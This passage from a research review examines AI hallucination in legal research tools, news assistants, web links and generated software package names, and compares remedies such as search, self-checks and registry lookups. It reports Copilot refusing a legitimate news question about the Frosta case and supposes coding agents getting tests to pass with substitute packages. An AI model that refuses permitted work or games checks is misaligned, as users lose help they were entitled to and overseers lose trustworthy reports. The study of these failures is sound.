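A newer paper, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), tests systems that the researchers built themselves. They combined four models with two search methods: BM25, which matches keywords, and E5, which matches meaning. On 149 questions about the EU's data protection law, between 20% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. GPT-5's rate was 20% with BM25 and 36% with E5, so the choice of search method mattered even for the newest model. However, E5 led to fewer contradicted claims. With E5, 5% of GPT-5's answers contained one, compared with 11% with BM25.

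Das and colleagues' lowest figure, 8%, should be treated with caution. It comes from a second set of questions about a French-language civil code. On that set, four of the eight systems have more answers with a contradicted claim than with any unsupported or contradicted claim, which is impossible if both counts use the same reference text.

### One question, four ways to fail

Suppose a lawyer asks whether police in California may search a car without a warrant to find the driver's identification. An older decision, *Arturo D.*, allowed a limited search of places where the driver might have hidden a wallet. The state's supreme court overruled it in *People v. Lopez*, so the answer is now no, unless some other ground justifies the search.

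If the search finds nothing relevant, the tool should report that, but the model may instead answer from its training data, where years of legal writing repeat the old rule. It may also base its answer on an irrelevant result. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by "Judge Luther A. Wilgarten", who is fictional, it offered a real but obscure ruling by another judge, possibly because the search matched the plaintiff's name, William Luther.

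A search of a case database can also return the wrong case, as Naboulsi notes. *Arturo D.* matches the lawyer's question almost word for word, and nothing in its text shows that a later court overturned it. Most search systems rank documents by how closely their text matches the query, but whether a case is binding depends on the court, the date and what happened afterwards. In the 2024 test, when asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal law, Lexis+ AI retrieved a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated term.

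Even when the model has the text of *Lopez*, it may misread it. Courts usually describe the rule they are about to reject, and a model can mistake that description for the decision. Lexis+ AI made this mistake when it presented the rule from *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *Lopez* in support. Westlaw's tool similarly reported that a court had recognised users' rights to what they created in the online game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing what the game's owner had announced.

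Finally, the tool may quote *Lopez* correctly but attach the quotation to a claim it doesn't support. It might cite the same passage both for the claim that *Lopez* rejected the old exception and for the claim that a court must always exclude evidence from such a search. The passage supports only the first claim, because it concerns whether the search was lawful, not what happens to the evidence. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that tests should examine the link between each important claim and its authority, including the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case.

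Magesh and colleagues compared each tool's answers with the documents it had retrieved to estimate how often different causes contributed to its hallucinations. Poor retrieval played a part in 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors, such as misreading a relevant document, played a part in 28% and 61%, respectively. A hallucination could have several causes, and the researchers could not see which passages the model received. Still, the figures suggest that better search would have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw.

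One safeguard may even have made errors harder to find. Westlaw marks overturned cases with a red flag, and its AI tool seemed to avoid citing them. But in several answers it stated a rule from an overturned case without a citation, so the lawyer had no link to follow for the claims most likely to be false.

### Answering without the right document

Retrieval would do less harm if models abstained whenever the search failed. But they might abstain less often than they would without retrieval, because related text makes a question look answerable. Testing this requires separating questions the documents can answer from questions they cannot. *Sufficient Context* (2024) does so by asking whether the documents are enough to infer the answer, and it labels each reply as correct, an abstention or a hallucination. A wrong answer is a reading error if the documents were sufficient. If they were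 not, the model should have abstained, and the remedy is to improve the search or make the model decline more readily.

Demir's experiment applies the same idea to law, using CaseHOLD, a test made from American court opinions. In each question, the model reads a passage that cites a case and picks, from five options, the missing description of what that case decided. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions replaced the right description with a similar one from another case.

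When the right answer was missing, the six language models still picked one of the wrong descriptions in 38% to 86% of cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate, and it got 88% of the original questions right. So a model that usually identifies the right authority can still often fail to detect that it is missing. These were mostly inexpensive models running with little reasoning, and stronger ones might do better. The experiment also didn't test the models without giving them options, so it does not show that seeing related text made them less likely to abstain.

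Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, chose a wrong description in 30% of the questions that had no right one. It also declined 26% of the questions that did have a right answer, while every language model declined fewer than 8%. Compared with Gemini, Jev gave about 130 fewer wrong citations on the altered questions but declined at least 660 more of the answerable ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation, which can reach a court, is than an unnecessary refusal, which makes a lawyer do one more search. Demir knows of no estimate of this for legal research.

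Combining the two types of model worked better than relying on one. When Demir accepted the best language model's answer only if a decision model agreed, the number of wrong citations halved. Questions on which the two models disagreed would go to a person.

### Dead links and invented links

Outside law, most search tools work from the open web, where pages disappear, so a dead link may be a real source that has gone offline or an address the model made up. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, distinguished the two by looking up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They called a link stale if the archive had ever saved a page at that address, and hallucinated if it had not. They checked about 23,000 links from ten systems that had answered up to 100 research questions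 in English and Chinese. Two of the systems were deep research agents, which search and read in many steps before writing a long report.

| System | Links checked | Dead | Never archived | Archived earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
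| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Gemini's deep research agent gave 113 links per question, of which about 15 had typically never been archived. OpenAI's agent gave 41, of which one or two had never been archived. Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than simpler search systems (10.7% compared with 4.8%). But Gemini supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than most of the simpler systems, so the difference between the two agents is more informative than their average. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may restrict links to pages the agent has visited, though they could not check this.

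The archive had no record of any of the dead links from GPT-4o search preview and three other OpenAI models. A system that copies addresses from a search index should sometimes return a page that has since gone offline. None of the dead links appeared to be such pages, which suggests that these models wrote some addresses from memory even with search available. The evidence is weak, however, because there were only 300 to 400 links per model.

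The rates of invention are less certain than the rates of dead links. Rao and colleagues describe the invention rates as lower bounds, but a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it also counts as invented, which raises the rates.

They then gave three models a small program, urlhealth, that tests a link and looks it up in the archive, so the models could check their own links and replace bad ones before finishing. On 435 questions from experts in many fields, the reported share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

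The results for GPT-5.1 were probably not quite that good. The study's breakdown lists 0.6% of GPT-5.1's links as dead but archived and 1.8% as likely invented, a total of 2.4%. The program could not classify another 19.7%, often because a site blocked automated visits. When the researchers opened a sample of unclassified links in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share applies to GPT-5.1, another 2% or so of all its links were dead. Even so, the check removed most of the bad links.

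The check worked less well with a weaker model. In a preliminary trial, GPT-5-nano ran it but kept proposing links that had already failed, in one case for 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links were still not live.

A working link, like a real case citation, shows only that the source exists. Rao and colleagues cite an audit of AI search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), which found that the cited pages fully supported only 51.5% of the generated sentences.

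## Product defaults in news assistants and search summaries

Most people who ask a chatbot about the news don't change its settings, so the company's defaults determine whether it searches the web, whether it answers when unsure, how long its answers are, what it does when it can't read a page, and whether it shows unrequested summaries. Researchers have run experiments on search, answer length and missing inputs. The evidence on refusing news questions comes mostly from comparing results from different dates, and the evidence on unrequested summaries is even more limited.

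### News answers from the free versions

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers AI assistants on their default settings, as ordinary users would encounter them. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 of the EBU's public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. ChatGPT was then running on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. Their makers have since replaced both models, so the results describe the products of mid-2025.

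The 30 core questions came from real searches by the broadcasters' audiences, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. Across the core and optional local questions, 271 journalists took part. They assessed each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions that its source did not express. They called an issue significant if it materially affected the aspect they were rating. For accuracy, this meant an error that could materially mislead the reader.

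By that standard, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. The table shows the significant issues by assistant. The last three columns are calculated from the study's published counts.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context | Quotations, of answers that had any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% | 11% |
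| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% | 11% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% | 4% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% | 20% |

Gemini looks far worse than the others in the first column because of its sourcing, but it had the lowest share of significant factual errors. The journalists marked an answer down on sourcing if the cited page did not support it or if it gave no direct sources. A true statement without a link would therefore count as a significant issue, although it is not a hallucination. Altered quotations are more clearly hallucinations, and Gemini had the most of those too.

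When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical Radio France programme as fact. It also changed the wording of one quotation. Its link for the programme led to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph*, and the video contained none of the information.

Results varied widely by type of question. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The organisers had to choose the questions well in advance, so few covered breaking news, which assistants handle badly.

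The wording of the requests may have affected the sourcing results. Each request began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the study had no comparison group without that instruction. In Naboulsi's experiment, asking for citations made models invent more of them. Asking for a named broadcaster's material might similarly encourage an assistant to credit that broadcaster with something it never reported.

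The raters also had an interest in the outcome, since their broadcasters' own content was at stake and the EBU is pressing regulators to act. Hiding the assistants' names protected the comparison between products from any resulting bias, but not the overall figure. Staff at each broadcaster checked every significant issue that journalists had flagged, which would catch unfair ratings more readily than missed errors.

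The BBC had run an earlier round by itself, and the share of answers with a significant issue in the BBC's results fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. In a press release, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. That would take a lot of journalists' time with the present method, because some needed several hours to check a single answer.

### Search on or off

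All four assistants in the broadcasters' study could search the web, but nobody ran them with search switched off for comparison. OpenAI has made that comparison with its own models on LongFact, a test of accuracy in long answers. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, which quotes an article in *Nature*, gives the share of false claims in answers about people or places.

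| Model | Search on | Search off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| o3 | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4o | not given | 1.1% |

Search removed about two-fifths of GPT-5's errors and a little over a third of o3's. The choice of model mattered more, since GPT-5 was more accurate without search than o3 was with it.

These rates are per claim, so even small ones add up over a long answer. If each answer made 50 claims and the errors were independent, a rate of 1.4% would leave at least one false claim in about half of all answers, and a rate of 0.8% would do so in about a third.

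Hallucination rates for the same family of models are much higher in other tests. *GPT‑5.2*, a blog post by stephenvantran (2025), cites figures that the news site Mashable took from OpenAI's documentation. On average, GPT-5 Thinking hallucinated 16.8% of the time, GPT-5.1 Thinking 12.7% and GPT-5.2 Thinking 10.9%. Browsing lowered the GPT-5.2 rate further.

A model working offline is least reliable on references. According to the *Nature* article, the AI researcher Akari Asai found that GPT-5 without internet access invented or garbled 39% of its citations, about half as many as GPT-4o. On LongFact, also offline, GPT-5 got 1.4% of its claims wrong. A product that turns search off by default may therefore do little harm to someone asking about a famous city but a lot to someone compiling a bibliography.

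News adds a difficulty that LongFact lacks, because the web itself may be wrong. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, notes that false claims about fast-moving events can spread widely before accurate reporting appears. A chatbot that searches before then may find little except the false claims. Chatbots probably picked up the invented disease bixonimania in much the same way.

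Without search, a model knows nothing about events after its training data end. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope after his death. Almost any news page would have corrected this, so ChatGPT presumably did not search, or did not use what it found. This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's comparison, because nobody repeated the question with the search setting changed.

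### Answering or declining

Chatbots used to decline to answer many more questions about the news. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares audits from August 2024 and August 2025, in which the company tested the ten leading chatbots on false claims circulating at the time. The share of questions that went unanswered fell from 31% to zero, while the share of replies that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard attributes both changes to web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events.

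The remaining replies debunked the claim, and their share also rose, from 51% to 65%. The headline about false information omits this increase. The table adds NewsGuard's audits from June and July 2025. Some of the percentages are calculated.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Did not answer | Debunked it | False, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
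| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

From one August to the next, the tools answered 31 more questions in every 100, giving 17 more false answers and 14 more correct ones. If nothing else had changed, a little over half of the extra answers would have been false. That share was much higher when Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess.

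But the models had also changed, search was more widespread, and each audit used new claims. Results also vary from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) shows that the tools declined fewer questions in July than in June, yet repeated fewer false claims. A month later, the share of answers that repeated false claims had risen by 15 points. The 17-point rise over a year is hard to interpret when the share can change by nearly as much in a single month.

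The samples are also small. The June audit had 330 replies from 11 chatbots, or 30 each. AdNews' *AI false information rate nearly doubles* (2025) gives some of the August rates for individual tools. Inflection's Pi repeated false claims 56.67% of the time, Perplexity 46.67%, Gemini 16.67% and Claude 10%. These rates are consistent with 30 replies per tool, in which case Claude would have given three false answers and Gemini five.

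Perplexity did badly in NewsGuard's test but best in the broadcasters' study, while Gemini did well in NewsGuard's test and worst in the broadcasters' study. The two studies measured different things. NewsGuard asked about claims it knew to be false and checked only whether the chatbot repeated them, while the broadcasters asked ordinary questions and also marked down poor sourcing. On factual accuracy alone, Gemini scored slightly higher than Perplexity in the broadcasters' study too.

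NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. Besides its ratings, it sells testing to AI companies, as its *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor* explains, and offers them a database of false claims. Its monthly "fail rate" combines false answers and non-responses because NewsGuard considers a non-response a way of avoiding the problem. The fail rate fell from 49% to 35% over the year, which is an improvement by that measure, but the tools got worse if a false answer is considered worse than no answer.

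The broadcasters asked 3,113 questions, including the optional local ones, and the assistants declined 17 (0.5%), compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. The EBU and BBC see this as a sign that assistants now answer whether or not they can answer well. However, the BBC's own error rate fell over the same period, so fewer refusals did not mean more errors overall. The 2.5-point drop in refusals was too small to change the error rate much in either direction.

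Assistants refuse some news questions that they should answer. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Copilot about the Frosta case, in which patients in a small town accused a doctor of abuse. Copilot replied that the topic was off limits, probably because it had triggered a safety filter. The case was one of Norway's biggest news stories, and NRK had covered it thoroughly. In a companion toolkit, the EBU and BBC list refusing legitimate news questions as a fault, along with an over-confident tone.

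A chatbot may decline to answer a news question because the topic is sensitive or because it has found no reliable source. Removing the first kind of refusal gives readers more news, but they get more guesses if the second kind is removed too. The broadcasters' and NewsGuard's totals don't separate the two, so they can't show which kind has become less common. A company could loosen its filters for news and still tell the model to say when its search has found nothing.

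### Instructions to be brief

The developer of a chatbot or app can give the model standing instructions, known as a system prompt, which users normally don't see. Many system prompts call for short answers. Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, explains that developers want short answers because they use fewer tokens, which makes them cheaper and faster.

Dora works for Giskard, a company that sells AI testing, and the blog post describes Giskard's own experiment. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) give the full account in their paper *Phare*. They gave 17 models the same questions under different system prompts. Some prompts were neutral, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user", and others asked for brevity, such as "Answer the question briefly". They used several versions of each type of prompt so that the result would not depend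 on one phrase.

Many of the questions presented a story from a satirical website as true. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National, a far-right party, won the elections. A model's answer was that Italy would send Carabinieri under a confidential plan called "Colère" (Rage), agreed between Emmanuel Macron and Giorgia Meloni. A good answer would have been that no such plan existed.

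Asking for brevity made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting this kind of misinformation. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest drop, from 84% to 64%, and GPT-4o fell from 74% to 63%. Since the researchers changed only the system prompt, the instruction very probably caused the drop.

The size of the effect is less certain because language models graded the answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet voted on each one, and all three were also among the models tested. Short answers give a grader less to go on, so a reply that doubts the premise without explaining why might not get credit. Le Jeune and colleagues had people check about 100 outputs for each part of the test.

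Dora suggests that a proper rebuttal takes space, so a model told to be brief must choose between a short false answer and an unhelpful rejection. This can't be the whole explanation, because "There is no such plan" is shorter than the story about the Carabinieri. Perhaps a request for a brief answer also implies that a simple one exists. The experiment tested neither idea.

Long answers also seem risky when the model has to supply details it doesn't have. Naboulsi's post-trained models, for example, invented references more often when asked for several paragraphs. Short answers seem to do the most harm when a question contains a false assumption that the answer should correct.

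The broadcasters' study only partly supports this. Participants described ChatGPT and Perplexity as giving longer, more detailed answers, and thought some answers from Copilot and Gemini were too vague. Copilot left out important context more than twice as often as ChatGPT or Perplexity. Factual accuracy did not follow the same pattern, as Gemini did best and ChatGPT worst. The assistants differ in many ways besides answer length, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of length as the Phare experiment did.

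The Phare experiment tested only the older type of model, which answers without first reasoning at length. A later round included newer models. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were little or no better at resisting hallucination than models from about 18 months earlier. Reasoning models were better at refuting a false claim stated directly, but no better when the claim was assumed in a leading question.

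Berenstein does not report a new test of brevity. A reasoning model can work out what is wrong with a question before it writes its short answer, so it may lose less accuracy than the older models did. Developers who want short answers could easily check this by running their own system prompt with and without the instruction to be brief on a set of questions with false premises.

### Missing values, images and pages

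Sometimes a request requires information the model never received because an upload failed, a web page blocked access, or the user left out a detail. The assistant can then report the problem or answer as if nothing were missing.

Le Jeune and colleagues tested this with tools, small programs that a model can call to make a booking or look something up. In Dora's example, a tool needs a first name, a surname and an age, but the user supplies only the names. The model should request the age, but the models tested often made one up and called the tool. Leaving out a required value lowered accuracy more than the other changes tested, such as adding extra details or giving a value in the wrong unit.

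By the second round in December 2025, most developers' models had improved little or not at all at using tools correctly, and reasoning helped little. Google's Gemini models had improved considerably, but from a low starting point.

OpenAI ran a similar test with images, using questions from CharXiv about charts in scientific papers but removing the charts. Its o3 model still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* describes the slide that presented this test. The slide also listed a "coding deception" rate of 50% for GPT-5, with a bar about a third as high as the one for o3's 47.4%. That mismatch is a reason for some caution about OpenAI's figures from the launch, although a small error would not explain a fall from 86.7% to 9%.

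The 9% is also specific to that test's instructions. A model has less room to point out that the chart is missing when it must answer with a single number than when it is asked to describe the chart. Many products require answers in a fixed format because other software has to read them.

Ordinary software could prevent some of these inventions without any change to the model. The product can check for the values a tool's description says it needs, or for an image attached to a message, and stop before the model writes anything if one is missing. A web page is harder to check because it may load without an error but contain only a login form or the first paragraph of an article.

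News sites often use technical blocks to keep AI assistants from opening their pages. Many of the broadcasters in the EBU and BBC study normally do this, but they lifted the blocks while they collected the answers and restored them afterwards. The study therefore measured how assistants performed when they could open the broadcasters' articles. Its results do not cover a normal day, when an assistant asked about a BBC story may be unable to open it.

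Paywalls have a similar effect. In its answer about Musk, Gemini attributed one claim to a Wikipedia page, which attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited an article in *Le Monde* that only subscribers could read. Neither the reader nor the Radio France journalist could tell from this where the claim came from.

### Summaries that appear unasked

Some products write summaries that nobody requested. In December 2024, Apple's iPhone software condensed a group of BBC news alerts into a notification that falsely said Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained because the statement appeared under its name. Apple first promised to label such summaries more clearly, then suspended them for news and entertainment apps in January 2025.

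The BBC's alerts were correct, so search and gaps in training had little to do with the error. The software had to fit several alerts into a line or two, but nobody reran the same alerts with more space, so this single incident does not establish that the length limit caused the error. The case is better evidence about who bears the consequences. The reader had not asked a question and had no particular reason to doubt the summary, and the BBC had no control over the text.

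Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reach far more people than any news chatbot. The EBU and BBC cite a survey in which more than half of people had seen an AI-generated search response, while only about 7% used AI assistants for news each week. They considered including AI Overviews in their study but found that Google often showed none for current news questions, including most of the 30 in the study. They call AI Overviews an important subject for future work. Gemini's error rates can't be used to estimate those of AI Overviews, which are a different product even though Gemini writes them.

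If Google withholds the summary for a news question, the user still has the ordinary search results, and an iPhone without Apple's summaries still shows the publisher's own headlines. A chatbot that declines to answer leaves its user with nothing, which is one reason companies dislike refusals. That reason hardly applies to a summary nobody requested, so the company can require much more confidence before showing one.

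Many readers will take such a summary at face value. In research the BBC published alongside the study, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, as did almost half of those under 35. In the same research, 42% said they would trust the original source less if a news summary contained errors. Fewer people may also be reaching the original articles. The *Financial Times* has reported a fall of 25% to 30% in readers arriving from search, although this alone doesn't show that AI summaries caused it.

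## Invented software package names and the remedies tried

A software package is a bundle of ready-made code, for example for reading spreadsheets or drawing charts, that programmers install instead of writing their own. Most Python packages come from PyPI and most JavaScript packages from npm, which are public registries where every package has a unique name. An install command looks up a name in the registry and downloads whatever package has that name. When AI models write code, they also choose which packages to use, and they sometimes name one that does not exist.

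Package names, like references, follow loose conventions that a model learns well, but the exact name of a given package is largely arbitrary. It may even differ from the name of the module that programmers import. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can turn the name of a real Google module into a package name that PyPI does not list. Invented names are a security risk because anyone can publish a package under an unused name, and a programmer who trusts the model may install it.

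### How often models invent packages

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Three of the models were commercial ones from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo) and the rest were open. All are now long out of date. The tasks came from the programming forum Stack Overflow and from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from install commands in the answers, and also asked each model which packages its code needed and which the original task needed. They then compared the names with full lists from the Python and JavaScript package registries.

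Of the 2.23 million package names the models generated, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%, while the best open model's rate was 13.63%.

The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%, so comparing repeated answers would miss many of these errors. Different models seldom invented the same name, however, and 81% of the distinct invented names appeared in only one model's output.

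Invention also increased with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. For the OpenAI models, the rate rose only slightly between 0 and 1, then sharply up to the maximum of 2, where it reached 8.9% for GPT-4 and 31.8% for GPT-3.5. The open models allowed temperatures up to 5, and at the highest settings they produced more invented names than real ones. Most products run at 0.7 to 1, so lowering the temperature would help little for models like OpenAI's. Other ways of excluding improbable words did not help either, as one would expect if the invented name is often the model's most probable answer.

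### Newer models and coding agents

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of invented names, at 3.63% of package mentions, and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest, at 5.02%. The open model DeepSeek V3.2's rate was 4.80%, so large open models seem to have caught up with commercial ones. But even the best of the five did only about as well as GPT-4 Turbo.

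The comparison with 2024 is approximate. Churilov took names only from the models' code and install commands, while Spracklen and colleagues also asked for lists of packages. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make their rates too low. The rates also depend on the counting rules, and Churilov's earlier versions gave rates about a quarter higher, most often because they counted a correct import statement as an invention when the module and its package had different names.

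In Churilov's data, all five models invented the same 104 names, which account for 42% of the invented mentions. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), which examined code from real chatbot conversations, found instead that newer models mostly invented names that appeared only once. The findings may differ because Churilov gave every model the same prompts, while real users ask about more varied things.

Models do much worse when the request contains a made-up package. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) calls these cases induced hallucinations, as opposed to natural ones. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), ten of the twelve prompts about nonexistent npm packages fooled at least 16 of the 17 models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) found that made-up names in the prompt raised the hallucination rate by up to 45 percentage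 points.

Less is known about coding agents, which can search the web and run commands themselves. In TrendAI's *slopsquatting when ai agents hallucinate malicious packages*, agents with web search invented about half as many packages as models without it, but the test had only 100 tasks and came from a security company. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) examines the harder case of a project that needs a package the agent cannot obtain, for example because it is on a private server. When a developer installs the documented packages and the project's tests pass, the setup probably works. A pass is weaker evidence when an agent does the installation, because the agent chooses its own commands and might get the tests to pass with a substitute for the missing package.

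### Retrieval, self-checks and fine-tuning compared

Spracklen and colleagues tried three remedies on two of their open models, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B and CodeLlama 7B.

- For retrieval, they built a database of statements about what each of the 20,000 most popular Python packages could be used for. The software added the five statements closest to the request to the prompt.
- For the self-check, they asked the model whether each package it had named was valid. If it said no, it had to answer again without that package, up to five times.
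- For fine-tuning, they trained each model further on answers from the main experiment, after removing the invented names.

They also combined all three. They measured any loss in code quality with HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, but only for the fine-tuned models.

| Remedy | DeepSeek: names invented | CodeLlama: names invented | DeepSeek: problems solved | CodeLlama: problems solved |
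|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.14% | 26.28% | 51.4% | 19.6% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% | not tested | not tested |
| Self-check | 13.04% | 25.51% | not tested | not tested |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% | 25.3% | 16.4% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% | not tested | not tested |

Fine-tuning prevented the most inventions, but DeepSeek then solved only half as many problems. Liu and colleagues retested the same fine-tuned models and found that CodeLlama's score dropped from 18.3% to 4.3%, although the earlier results had shown only a small loss. They also found that the models often ignored instructions about how to format an answer. Combining all three remedies reduced inventions only slightly more than fine-tuning alone, and presumably lowers code quality as much, since it includes fine-tuning.

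Part of the damage may have come from training on requests for lists of packages rather than for code. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) proposes narrower training that targets only the words forming an invented name, to avoid changing the rest of the model's behaviour.

The self-check works only if a model can detect the names it invented. In a separate test, DeepSeek distinguished real names from invented ones with more than 75% accuracy, while CodeLlama classified most names as valid. This fits the table, where the self-check barely changed CodeLlama's rate.

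The effect of retrieval depends on the programming language. Djire and colleagues tested it on eight small open models, where it lowered the average share of invented package names from 29.7% to 18.1%. The share fell by 10.7 percentage points for Python, 23.4 for Ruby and 24.9 for Rust, but rose by 12.7 for JavaScript. The researchers suspect that the npm index, or the way the system searched it, caused the increase. In the same experiment, a self-check lowered the average to 25.6%. Setting the temperature to 0 lowered it by the same amount without a second round of answers.

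Combining retrieval with a self-check is not reliably better than using either one alone. Liu and colleagues tested the combination on five open models with a different set of prompts, and the table shows the share of package names that were invented.

| Model | No remedy | Retrieval | Self-check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder | 8.39% | 5.77% | 7.55% | 6.17% |
| CodeLlama | 6.27% | 5.94% | 3.98% | 1.30% |
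| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3.25% | 3.33% | 1.95% | 2.54% |
| Llama 3 | 4.93% | 4.79% | 3.93% | 4.34% |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.71% | 5.15% | 4.22% | 4.76% |

The combination worked best only for CodeLlama, but the number of packages CodeLlama named also fell from 1,004 to 231, so the user lost about three-quarters of the real suggestions. Answers took 1.3 to 2.7 times as long as with no remedy.

### Checking names against the registry

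All these remedies make an invented name less likely, but as *YUL* (2026) points out, remedies of this kind cannot guarantee that an invented package stays out of a project. A registry lookup does guarantee this, at least for names that nobody has registered.

PackMonitor, the program that Liu and colleagues built, looks up package names while the model is writing. It holds a list of 706,618 PyPI names. When the model starts an install command, the program sets the probability of any next token to zero if that token could not lead to a listed name. If the list contained only "numpy" and "numba", the model could follow "num" with "py" or "ba" but not with "bers", and it could not stop at "num".

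With PackMonitor running, none of the five models invented a package name, and their HumanEval scores did not change, but answers took 7% to 28% longer. The absence of invented names follows from the design, because the researchers checked names against the same PyPI index that PackMonitor enforces. The unchanged scores are not surprising either, because PackMonitor acts only on `pip install` commands. For the same reason, it would miss an invented name in a file that lists a project's packages.

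A drawback is that the model must finish with a listed name, even if it has not learned the right one. The programmer may get a real package that does something else, whereas an invented name would at least have caused an error message. Liu and colleagues did not test how well the replacements suited the task. A safer design might check the name once it is complete and let the model withdraw it. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes a similar system, which attempts a repair only when the package cannot be found on PyPI.

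A lookup can't show whether a real package suits the task. Djire and colleagues compared each suggestion with a set of ten suitable packages: the one they had written the task around and the nine with the most similar descriptions. On average, only about 15% of the suggestions were in the set. The models were small, and the set must have left out some packages that would have worked, but most of the names that passed a lookup would still have failed this test. A model can also suggest the right package but an outdated version of it. *YUL* mainly addresses this problem.

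A lookup also accepts an invented name once somebody has registered it, so Spracklen and colleagues consider filtering by a list ineffective. Judging by Churilov's figures, this seems too pessimistic. About six months after the experiment, 25 of the 2,282 invented names had been registered, so a lookup would still have caught almost 99% of them. Even these few exceptions matter, because at least one of the 25 packages contained malware. Churilov also found that at least 23 of the names suggested by the models had hosted malware in the past.

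A package's registration date could help detect hallucinated names. *Importing Phantoms* counts a package as hallucinated if it first appeared after the model's training data ends, since the model cannot have learned about it. A product could warn about such packages, though it would also flag new ones that an agent had found by searching.

Finally, a lookup can reject valid names. Python's built-in modules need no installation and do not appear on PyPI. Djire and colleagues found that counting them as inventions overstated the rate by up to 9.4 points. Many companies also keep private packages on their own servers. A developer can add both to the list, but somebody has to keep it up to date.

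### Other content that software can look up

A program can also look up articles in Crossref or PubMed, look up court decisions in legal databases, and test links by opening them. But a failed check is less conclusive here than with PyPI, where nobody can install a package that isn't listed. An article missing from Crossref may be real, and a dead link may once have worked, so a person still has to check many of the failures, as with publishers' reference checks. Passing the lookup also proves little about content, since misattributed articles and overturned cases are in these databases too.

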